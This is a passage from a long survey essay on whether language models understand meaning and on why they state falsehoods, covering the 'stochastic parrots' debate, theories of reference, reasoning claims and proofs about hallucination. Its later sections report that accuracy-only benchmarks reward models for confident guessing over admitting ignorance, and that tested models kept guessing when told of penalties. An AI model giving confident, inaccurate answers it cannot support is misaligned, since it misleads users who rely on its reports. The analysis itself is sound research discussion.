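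Bender and Koller's remarks on translation show how they would deal with contrary evidence. Researchers had begun to train translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences. Bender and Koller write that if such systems ever matched those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They also propose another reading, that accurate translation does not require understanding. This reading is consistent, but anyone who applies it to every task in turn gives up the prediction that a form-only system will fail.

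They also cite evidence about how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it, and infants learning English could learn Mandarin speech sounds from a person in the room but not from a recording. Toddlers learn a new word from someone attending to the same object as they are, but not from a voice behind a screen. These findings are good evidence that children need more than exposure to speech, but weaker evidence about machines, which train on many thousands of times more words than a child hears and may learn in a way no child could.

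### The parrot passage

A year later Bender returned to the argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, written with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym of Margaret Mitchell. The paper made the phrase "stochastic parrots" famous. The passage that introduces the phrase is about a page long. Gebru and Mitchell both lost their jobs at Google amid the dispute over the paper.

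"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, the world or the reader's mind, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". It also argues that readers interpret a stranger's words by picturing who wrote them. Because machine text has no such person behind it, the paper calls any implicit meaning readers find there "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language".

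If people find meaning in any fluent text, their impression that a chatbot understands them is poor evidence that it does. But they could have this tendency whether or not the chatbot understands them, so the tendency isn't evidence that it lacks understanding.

Most of the paper concerns other harms. Bender, Gebru and colleagues cite an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They warn of "documentation debt", which developers incur when they collect too much text to document afterwards. Extremists could use a model to fill recruitment forums with imaginary sympathisers, and outsiders could extract personal information from a model's training data. Fluent mistranslation is also a danger. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man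 after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. Few of these harms depend on the parrot passage, since a model that understood language would, for example, use just as much electricity.

### The clarifications of 2026

Bender and Mitchell both returned to the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2026. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender explains that it is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. Bender says that a model producing something new does not refute it, because a remix can be new. Bender also grants that models trained on both images and text meet the 2020 definition of understanding, though in an extremely thin way, because they connect words to something other than words, namely pictures.

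In *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*, Mitchell insists that the phrase "stochastic parrot" applies to language models and was never about "AI". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly complains that the term AI lumps together unrelated technologies, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess or match photographs of faces. If the phrase applies only to language models, it doesn't fully describe a chatbot that searches the web and runs code, because the language model is only part of that system.

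The concession about images may also extend to agents that act on computer files. In 2020 Bender and Koller accepted that communicative intents can be about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems. If a user asks an agent to delete last week's draft and it deletes the right file, it has connected an expression to the thing in the file system that the user meant. By the 2020 definition, that seems to be a limited kind of understanding, achieved without a camera or body.

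Evidence can count against the phrase even if it is a description, since descriptions can be inaccurate. Bender is entitled to say that it was never a hypothesis that models would fail at certain tasks, which success at those tasks could refute. But according to the surrounding passage, a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and researchers can look inside a network for a world model and check whether the output depends on it. The same paper states that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models do well on tests of understanding, and cites experiments in which scores collapsed once researchers removed accidental clues from the questions. If those failures supported the view, success on equally careful tests should weaken it.

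Salvaggio (2026), who writes on AI and makes art with it, defends the passage in a close reading. He allows that a language model may have a model of "its own world", meaning the patterns in how people talk, but says it lacks access to the state of the actual world. In his view, even a chatbot that checks a timetable and reports that a train has left is only responding to more text. This reading makes the sentence defensible by narrowing its claim a good deal. A passenger who reads the departure board also learns about the train from text, so the difference has to lie in what the passenger already knows about trains. The dispute is about whether a network could have acquired some of that knowledge.

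Salvaggio concedes that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners, but argues that the training data captures only the surface of this activity, without the intent behind it. He finds it hardest to accept that an LLM has no model of the reader's mind, because companies use human ratings to fit its output to a reader they have imagined.

The forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* objects to the wording because a system that stitches forms together by the probabilities of their combinations is a Markov chain, which modern language models are not. A simple Markov text generator chooses each word by looking up what has most often followed the last few. Bender and her co-authors knew the difference, since they contrast older models that use about five preceding words with newer ones that use far more. Their wording is loose enough to cover both kinds, because a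 modern model also assigns probabilities to the next token given the text so far. However, a modern model cannot get these probabilities by looking up counts, because almost any passage of a few hundred words has never been written before. It has to calculate them, and "haphazardly" describes that calculation poorly.

Some who keep the parrot metaphor are not much interested in whether new capabilities refute it. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) think both sides have misdiagnosed the problem, because the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They use the parrot to specify what people give up when they hand over mental work to a machine, which benchmarks are not designed to measure.

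### Other accounts of meaning

Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that they define "meaning" wrongly, and replied that their definition is as general as they could make it. Several philosophers and cognitive scientists nevertheless start from a different definition. The word "coconut" is a convenient test, since O was supposed not to know what it refers to.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), argue that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. To have the concept of a coconut is to connect it in the right ways with palm trees, shells, food and weight, which a person who has never seen a coconut can do. Many words, such as "justice" and "unicorn", have no object to point to. If meaning consists of such roles, a network could acquire it from text, provided its internal states relate to one another roughly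 as a person's concepts do. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that deciding whether a model has acquired meaning requires examining how its internal states are related, and that its design, training data and objective are not enough to settle the question. They therefore reject the basis of the 2020 argument, which relies on the training data alone.

The standard worry about this theory is that relations alone may not determine what a concept is about. Bender and Koller cite Stevan Harnad's version, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese dictionary and finds only more Chinese in every definition. Piantadosi and Hill's view is most plausible if the relations are so rich that only one assignment of words to things fits them. Trillions of tokens might come closer to this than a dictionary, which falls far short, but no one has shown that they are enough.

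A different reply places meaning outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this tradition to LLMs in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). The strings in the training data trace back to people who picked and ate coconuts, and this may be enough for a model's "coconut" to refer to coconuts. It would not matter that O could not pick out a coconut, just as Putnam could refer to elms without being able to identify one.

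Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that this history may be sufficient for reference, which is less than understanding. A photocopier also reproduces strings with the right history, but nobody thinks it knows about the things the words refer to. Much depends on whether a model uses words as a member of the community that gave them their reference, or only passes them on. If membership requires an intention to speak as others do, then communicative intent is again a requirement.

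Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that the later stages of training can connect a language model's internal states to the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) separates five things that people call grounding and argues that the important one is reference, the connection between an internal state and what it is about. On their theory, a state is about coconuts if it carries information about coconuts and has the function of doing so. A function comes from a history of selection, as the heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for pumping it. Pretraining selects for likely text, but when people rate answers, they partly judge whether the answers are true, so training on these ratings can preserve internal states because they track the world. Mollo and Millière add that giving a model pictures or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for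 reference.

This account is less opposed to Bender and Koller's than it appears. Their argument covers only systems trained on form alone, and they suggested that records of whether a conversation had succeeded could help a machine learn meaning. Mollo and Millière in effect say that developers have since supplied something similar. The weak point is that raters reward answers that seem right to them, so a state that training preserved for this reason might have the function of pleasing raters. Tasks whose answers a program can check avoid this problem, but they connect the model to little beyond mathematics and code.

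### Language as an activity

Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann question a premise of the whole discussion, that language is a thing data could contain. *Large Models of What?* (2024) identifies two assumptions behind claims about LLMs' linguistic abilities, that a language is a complete object a model could capture and that data could record all of it. They argue instead that language is something people do, which involves a body, other participants and something at stake, since speakers can lose a friendship or a job when a conversation goes wrong. They find none of these features in LLMs.

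Their main example is "algospeak", altered vocabulary people use on social media to get past automatic moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". A model can learn the word once enough people have written it. But people coined it while struggling to talk to each other under threat of removal, and that struggle is not in the text.

An example from law may support the point about incomplete data. A commenter in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, mentions a finding by law professors that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. The commenter attributes this to training on written judgments, which often leave out considerations that moved the judges.

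Birhane and McGann make a strong case that LLMs do not take part in language as people do. Many who credit the models with some understanding would agree. Whether taking part in this way is necessary for understanding, or only for being a speaker in the full human sense, depends on how broadly "understanding" is defined.

### The appearance of reasoning

Reasoning raises the same problem as meaning, because a model may produce the right words by the wrong process. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, examine abduction, which is inference from an observation to a possible explanation. For example, someone who sees a wet lawn might conclude that it rained, when a sprinkler could have been the cause. In a stronger form of abduction, the reasoner compares several explanations and accepts the best.

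A chatbot asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then settle on the battery. This looks like the stronger form of abduction, choosing the best explanation, but according to Floridi and colleagues it only has an "abductive appearance". People have written many explanations of this kind, and the model reproduces their usual pattern, including ending on the most likely cause. A person who sees smoke infers that there is a fire in the world, whereas the model predicts the word "fire" in a sentence. Floridi and colleagues nonetheless agree with the discovery-engine account that LLMs are a useful source of hypotheses. They call this a contribution to discovery and leave justification to the people who test the hypotheses.

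Their case rests mainly on the claim that the models lack grounding and cannot check their output against reality. Randomness matters less to it than the word "stochastic" suggests, since a detective who tossed a coin to decide which theory to examine first could still reason well about each. They restrict their claims to text-only models, and they say that a model which needs outside tools to verify its ideas "only proves the point". That is reasonable if the question is about the model alone, but it leaves open whether the model and its tools together can reason.

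When a model beats people at a puzzle, Floridi and colleagues suggest that it met many similar ones in training, and when it fails on an altered version, they take this as a sign that it never grasped the original. Each explanation is plausible in particular cases, but together they could explain nearly any result unless someone specifies beforehand which puzzles are too new for the model to solve by familiarity. Open mathematical problems offer such a test because they have no published solutions to imitate. In February 2026 a reader of Leiter Reports pointed to new AI-assisted solutions of several problems posed by Paul Erdős, and judged that they fell between known techniques and new ones, somewhat closer to the known. Models have since gone well beyond those results.

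### Inferring intelligence from performance

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that people credit one another with general intelligence on the basis of conversation and problem-solving, without examining each other's brains, and that fairness requires the same standard for LLMs. They start by defining general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They then remove some requirements that no individual person could meet, such as perfection and mastery of every field, and deny that an intelligent system has to resemble a human or surpass one.

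Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, which a Turing test examines. The next is expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads and solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and his co-authors judged in February 2026 that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and that this is already more than we ask of people.

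*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report and discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes replies to several familiar objections to calling LLMs intelligent. Each reply separates intelligence from something that usually accompanies it in humans. According to these replies, a body is unnecessary, because we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Independent goals are also unnecessary, since an oracle that spoke only when consulted could still be wise. LLMs learn from far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Having a world model means only having "the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed".

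Under that last definition, any system that answers questions well enough has a world model. Bender and her colleagues deny that a model's text is based on any representation of the world, and a correct answer about a hypothetical coconut does not show how the model produced it.

Johnson presents the stochastic parrot objection as the claim that LLMs recombine patterns and "therefore must fail on truly new problems". Chen and his co-authors dismiss hypotheses that "retreat before each new success", as quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), an anonymous set of reading notes. This reply works against anyone who keeps predicting failure just beyond what current models can do. It also applies to the octopus test, which predicts that systems trained only on linguistic form will eventually reveal their lack of understanding. It does not apply to Bender's 2026 position,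 which predicts no such failure.

### Replies to the *Nature* comment

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected in the Daily Nous discussion that the definition fails because good behaviour does not guarantee intelligence. In an example that goes back to Ned Block, a machine only looks up its replies in a table that lists a good reply to every possible conversation. The machine would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

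Maudlin's table is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour than to defining it by behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁴⁰, possible conversations just 200 tokens long, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows that the table could not exist, but says this doesn't matter because his point is conceptual. Chen and his co-authors can still give up the definition and keep the inference. Since no LLM can be such a table, something more compact has to account for its answers to new questions, and intelligence remains one of the candidates.

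Maudlin's other, better argument is that when we judge a person to be intelligent, we rely both on what they say and on our knowledge that a human brain produced it. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but would need to look harder after learning that a factory nearby makes convincing imitations. Similarly, it is not prejudiced to ask for more evidence from a machine that engineers built to produce human-sounding text. This argument weakens conversation as evidence more than it weakens problem-solving, because a proof's validity does not depend on who or what wrote it.

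In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) criticises Chen and his co-authors for treating people and LLMs as two black boxes to be compared by their outputs. He calls this symmetry "fictitious". He argues that our concept of intelligence comes from humans, and that we have no other explanation for what humans do. LLMs, however, are designed, and in his view the statistical optimisation of token prediction is enough to explain their behaviour. Establishing that they have general intelligence would therefore require behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain.

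The asymmetry is real, but the explanation covers less than Vannacci needs. "It was optimised to predict tokens" describes what training rewarded but doesn't explain how the network gets a difficult token right. Evolution optimised human bodies for reproduction, but that doesn't explain how people do algebra. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that researchers cannot yet explain why their methods worked so well. Vannacci's test also seems impossible for any physical system to pass. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, a known mechanism would fully account for human behaviour too, and people would be no less intelligent.

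Other critics objected to the definition. Daniel Story noted on Daily Nous that the comment measures intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then calls it anthropocentric to include tasks that need a body. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a similar slip, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own history. Both complaints are sound. A consistent version of the claim would credit LLMs only with a general ability in tasks that people can do through text.

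A commenter on Leiter Reports asked what "it" refers to when people ask whether an LLM is intelligent. To the commenter, the line between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between two users' conversations, seemed to be a product of marketing, whereas Kant and Marx were plainly two people. Someone replied that LLMs do exist, unlike in 1926. The question still matters in practice, because anyone judging "the LLM" has to specify whether they are including the tools attached to the model.

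Another thread concerned whether LLMs only interpolate, which means filling gaps between their training examples. A commenter cited work by LeCun and colleagues on why this is hard to test. A new point on a line can easily fall between two known points. But when each example has thousands of dimensions, almost every new example lies outside the region the old ones enclose, so nearly everything a network does with new input counts as extrapolation. The commenter thought it more useful to ask what algorithms a network runs and to check the answer by intervening in the network.

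### What a thought experiment leaves open

Thought experiments are good for testing definitions. The look-up table shows that most people do not mean "behaves well" by "intelligent", and Putnam's elms show that a word can refer to something its user cannot recognise. In each case, the inventor decides how the imaginary system works. Bender and Koller decide that O only finds patterns among words, and Searle decides that the person in the room follows rules without learning any Chinese. Readers who accept these assumptions will often accept the conclusion.

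The octopus thought experiment stipulates that O learns only associations, but nobody stipulated what a real network would learn from trillions of tokens. It might learn only associations like O's, an internal map of the world the text describes that it was never explicitly trained to build, or some of both. The thought experiment cannot show which of these is correct, but they predict different results when researchers alter the questions or change the network's internal states.

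Some of the disagreement would remain even if such experiments showed that a model tracks coconuts, ropes and bears much as a person does. Bender could accept every measurement and still say that the model has no communicative intent and that nobody is accountable for its words, while Piantadosi and Hill could say that the same measurements show it has the concepts. They would then agree on the facts about the model but disagree about whether to call what it has "meaning".

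## Why models state falsehoods, and what to call it

Critics often cite hallucinations as a sign that language models don't understand the text they produce. Several groups have tried to prove when a model must produce falsehoods, using statistics or the theory of computation and assuming nothing about whether the model understands anything. Their results rest on different assumptions, and only one kind supports the popular claim that hallucination is inevitable, in a very narrow sense.

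### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied what they call arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Their example is a sentence about what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. Arithmetic facts are different, because someone who knows the rules can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the comparison before.

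Their proof depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability turn up about that often in natural text. Pretraining pushes a model towards this, because rescaling probabilities that are systematically too high or too low reduces the model's penalty.

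Suppose that 20% of the lunch facts in the training text appear there exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also roughly the chance that the next lunch fact anyone writes down will be new to the model. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to lunches that the training text never mentioned. It can't tell which of them took place, and there are vastly more imaginable lunches than real ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. In full, with at least 99% probability:

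hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is only 0.007, and the term before it is tiny whenever falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

Kalai and Vempala assume error-free training text, at most one such fact per document, no prompt, and unseen facts that are about equally likely to be true. The first three assumptions mostly make the model's task easier, so real conditions may well be worse. They also assume that the model is calibrated, which developers can change and later training often does. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable.

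The theorem does not explain invented citations well. Books and articles appear in bibliographies, indexes and their authors' CVs, so few occur only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala conclude that statistics alone does not force a model to invent references, and suggest limited capacity as another cause. If the same is true of published judgments, a better model or a database could have prevented an error like the fake case in *Mata v. Avianca*.

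### Producing valid statements is harder than recognising them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". They compare writing valid statements with sorting a pile of statements into valid and invalid ones. Half the pile comes from the training text, again assumed to be free of errors, and half consists of random errors. Any language model can do the sorting by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and rejecting the rest.

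The sorting can go wrong by accepting an error. This happens only if the model gives that error a fairly high probability, in which case the model will sometimes write it. The sorting can also go wrong by rejecting valid statements. A calibrated model spends about as much probability on the rejected statements as the training text does. Valid statements can account for little of it, since there are few of them and each falls below the threshold, so the rest goes to errors. Mistakes in sorting therefore imply mistakes in writing:

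error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid replies ÷ possible errors) − calibration gap

The factor of 2 arises because valid and invalid statements each make up half the pile. A question about a birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, a ratio of about 0.5%. If the sorting goes wrong 10% of the time and the calibration gap is 1%, the model errs at least 20% − 0.5% − 1% of the time, or about 18%.

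For birthdays, which follow no pattern, the error rate again depends on how many facts appear only once. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It would rarely miss Einstein's, which appears many times. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in the autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates: 3 July (written "03-07", read here as day-month), 15 June and 1 January.

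Other errors occur because the model is badly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The answer follows from a simple rule, but the model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one D. We can learn more about a model's abilities from a failure like this than from a wrong birthday.

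The bound covers any system fitted to the distribution of its training text, whether it writes one word at a time or a whole page at once. Next-word prediction is therefore not the only cause of falsehoods, although it can lead a model to begin a sentence it has no true way to finish. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce language one word at a time.

### Why guessing survives later training

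Developers can train a base model to admit ignorance, and to some extent they do, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with a 30% chance of being right about a date averages 0.3 points by guessing and gets none for saying "I don't know". Guessing has the higher average score as long as the model has any chance of being right.

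Now suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points. The same guess, with a 30% chance of being right, scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average. Abstaining still scores 0, so it is better. A guess breaks even at 75% confidence, because 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. An examiner can set the threshold at any confidence *t* by deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points per error, which is 1 point for 50% and 9 points for 90%.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score an admission of ignorance lower than an answer with invented details. The researchers want popular benchmarks to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside all the others.

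Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version in *Nature*. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than its GPT-5-mini on ordinary accuracy, although o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. With stated penalties for errors, GPT-5-mini scores higher.

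They also tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the score of every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the second step chose the better answer instead of abstaining.)

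Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong, even though the instructions were to answer only when more than 75% confident. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

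This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful remedy. It is weaker evidence that they explain most of the remaining hallucination, because nobody in the experiment trained a model under the new scoring. The models were also not cautious enough when told the penalty, which suggests that they judge their own reliability poorly or that their learned habit of guessing is too strong for an instruction to undo. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in describing hallucination as a problem of incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". But OpenAI concedes in its own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Even if benchmarks encourage hallucination, developers share the responsibility because they choose which scores to pursue.

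### In what sense hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a much more general conclusion with a different argument. They treat a language model as a program that returns text for every input, and say it hallucinates if it fails to match a "ground truth" function, which assigns one correct answer to each question.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. It numbers the models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all the earlier models, every model is wrong about infinitely many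 questions. The list can include every model in use today, in every state of its training, so more data or a better design won't eliminate these errors.

The proof is valid, but the "truth" in it is a function constructed to contradict the models. It doesn't show that birthdays, court judgments or the facts of chemistry form such a function. Xu and colleagues also give some more natural examples, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ of these strings, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than that must fail once *n* is large enough. No computer could print the list for *n* = 100 either, since it has about 10³⁰ entries.

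Later papers have repeated the argument. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates it with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model is incapable of generating. No model can comply, but the request is a paradox and has little to do with why a chatbot invents a dissertation title. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) infers from a version of the theorem that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That doesn't follow, because an infinite set of errors can still be extremely rare. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words, and only those, would fail on infinitely many questions, but users would hardly ever ask one.

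Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove this observation formally in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the diagonal result, but show that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero. The proof requires some prior knowledge of how long the inputs will be, but no assumptions about the structure of language or truth.

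Their result is also less practical than it sounds. If nothing is known about how answers relate to one another, a model is guaranteed to be right only about answers it has seen, so having enough data might mean having examples of nearly every question people are likely to ask. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Suzuki and colleagues do establish that data or training, not the diagonal argument, explains a real model's frequent errors.

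The claim that hallucination is inevitable weakens further when models can abstain or look things up. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem does not apply to systems that can draw on outside knowledge about the truth. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that can't hallucinate because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would be a very poor chatbot, so the difficulty is avoiding falsehoods while still answering a wide range of questions.

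### How often current models get facts wrong

The published rates for 2026 measure different things. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) reports figures from system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) reports results from the company Vectara's leaderboard, which tests whether a summary stays faithful to a document supplied with the request.

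| Test | What counts as a failure | Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, factual accuracy | A response with incorrect information | GPT-5.2, with web browsing | Up to 5.8% |
| OpenAI, factual accuracy | A response with incorrect information | GPT-5.2, without browsing | Up to 10.9% |
| Anthropic, false premises | Not correcting a false assumption in the question | Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.8% |
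| Vectara, March 2026 | A summary unfaithful to its source | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |
| Vectara, March 2026 | A summary unfaithful to its source | GPT-5.2 | 10.8% |
| Vectara, March 2026 | A summary unfaithful to its source | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.2% |

Access to sources through browsing cuts GPT-5.2's rate by nearly half but still leaves many errors. The Vectara test gives the model all the information it needs, so the theorems about rare facts don't explain why it would fail there. The test's results also depend heavily on the documents used. On an older set, GPT-5 scored 1.4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.7%.

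Models hallucinate much more often on harder questions. One benchmark requires them to cite a source for each factual claim, then checks whether the source supports it. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated in about 30% of cases.

It can even be unclear whether a higher score is better. Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 scores of 89.5% and 91.8% on two further tests, which the article reporting them calls "hallucination rates around 90 percent". But the article also treats the higher score as better, so the scores must be success rates, with failures at roughly 10%. All these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones.

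### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

According to Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence "hallucinates"* (2023), the word "hallucination" became common in the modelling of neurons in the 1970s, and by the mid-1980s researchers such as Eric Mjolsness were using it for networks that generated images. They treated hallucination as something to explore rather than a fault. By 2017, specialists in language were using the word for plausible inventions. Almost everyone agrees that this use is a metaphor, because a human hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and a text model perceives nothing.

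Oliver Bown objects that the term "hallucination" wrongly implies a different, healthy state in which the model reports facts. In *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, he describes asking GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing. GPT-4 added "Evolution by Any Other Name?", the title of a different paper on a related subject. It produces correct titles by the same process, so Bown suggests that everything it writes is a hallucination.

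He is right about how the program chooses tokens. But distinguishing true output from false is still useful when the same process produces both, just as it is useful to separate good forecasts from bad ones made with the same weather model. A well-supported answer can also differ detectably from a guess. Repeated guesses tend to differ from one another, which is why the consistency check worked on SimpleQA, and researchers have found circuits inside a model that help distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

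"Confabulation", Hinton's preferred term, comes from the study of memory, where it means filling a gap with an invention, without intending to deceive. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it in a narrower technical sense, for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that are arbitrary or change from one attempt to the next. The three birthdays for Kalai fit this definition, but a popular myth that a model repeats in the same form every time does not. The narrower term is useful because it picks out errors that people can detect by asking again.

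Some philosophers prefer the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for its truth. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that ChatGPT "cannot care" about truth, and that the term "hallucination" is misleading and potentially damaging. Defenders of "bullshit" distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that chatbots produce soft bullshit, but whether chatbots also produce the hard kind depends on whether they can have intentions.

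If a machine's output is bullshit whenever the machine cannot care about truth, then every machine produces bullshit, including a pocket calculator, and nobody says that of calculators. Defenders of the term reply that chatbots, unlike calculators, are built to sound convincing rather than to be accurate. That was a fair description of pretraining and of much training on human ratings, but it is less accurate for training that rewards only answers that pass a program's check.

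In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) says a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Evidence could settle whether a model does this. Fisher thinks models can bullshit but need not if they have suitable guardrails. By her definition, a chatbot that checks its draft against a database before replying would bullshit less than one that doesn't, even if neither cares about anything.

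Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words because each borrows from human psychology and none helps people understand the errors. Their own phrase, "factual chatbot mistakes", is probably the safest for most purposes. The choice has some practical effect, because "hallucination" can make an error sound like a temporary fault in the software, while "bullshit" draws attention to the company that sells it and gives users reason to distrust even the answers that happen to be right.

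### What the mathematics means for the four accounts

These results partly match what supporters of the stochastic-parrot account expected, since even a model trained only on true text can produce falsehoods. But none of the proofs involves meaning, and they would apply equally to a system that understood every word, so a wrong birthday is not evidence that a model lacks understanding. Kalai and Vempala write that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy.

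It is not evidence of understanding either. On the view that models understand, a model that states a falsehood is like a student guessing in an exam, a comparison Kalai and colleagues use. But a good student usually knows when she is guessing, and the negative scores on SimpleQA show that the four models either could not tell well enough when they were guessing or did not act on it. Errors about things a model could have worked out, such as the number of Ds in a word, are better evidence against understanding than errors about arbitrary facts. Still, R1's success at counting the Ds shows how quickly a particular failure can disappear.

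The discovery-engine account fits the mathematics best, because it does not assume that a generator is right every time. The sorting theorem also gives a reason to separate generating from checking, since recognising a valid statement is in a sense easier than producing one. Bown similarly describes GPT as a generator of ideas that needs "a discerning human on evaluation duty", and some researchers value errors as a source of new ideas. However, if no accessible record contains a person's birthday, a checker has no more information about it than the model has.

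The scoring is the most relevant part for people worried about existential risk. Developers wanted honest answers but rewarded correct ones, and got confident guesses. This is a small example of training that produces something other than what its designers intended. Guessing under a badly chosen rule is still very different from deliberate deception, and these theorems do not show that models will become uncontrollable. Xu and colleagues do sensibly conclude that LLMs without outside aids or human control should not make safety-critical decisions automatically, though the measured error rates support this advice better than the diagonal proof does.

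## Tests that change the question or look for copied text

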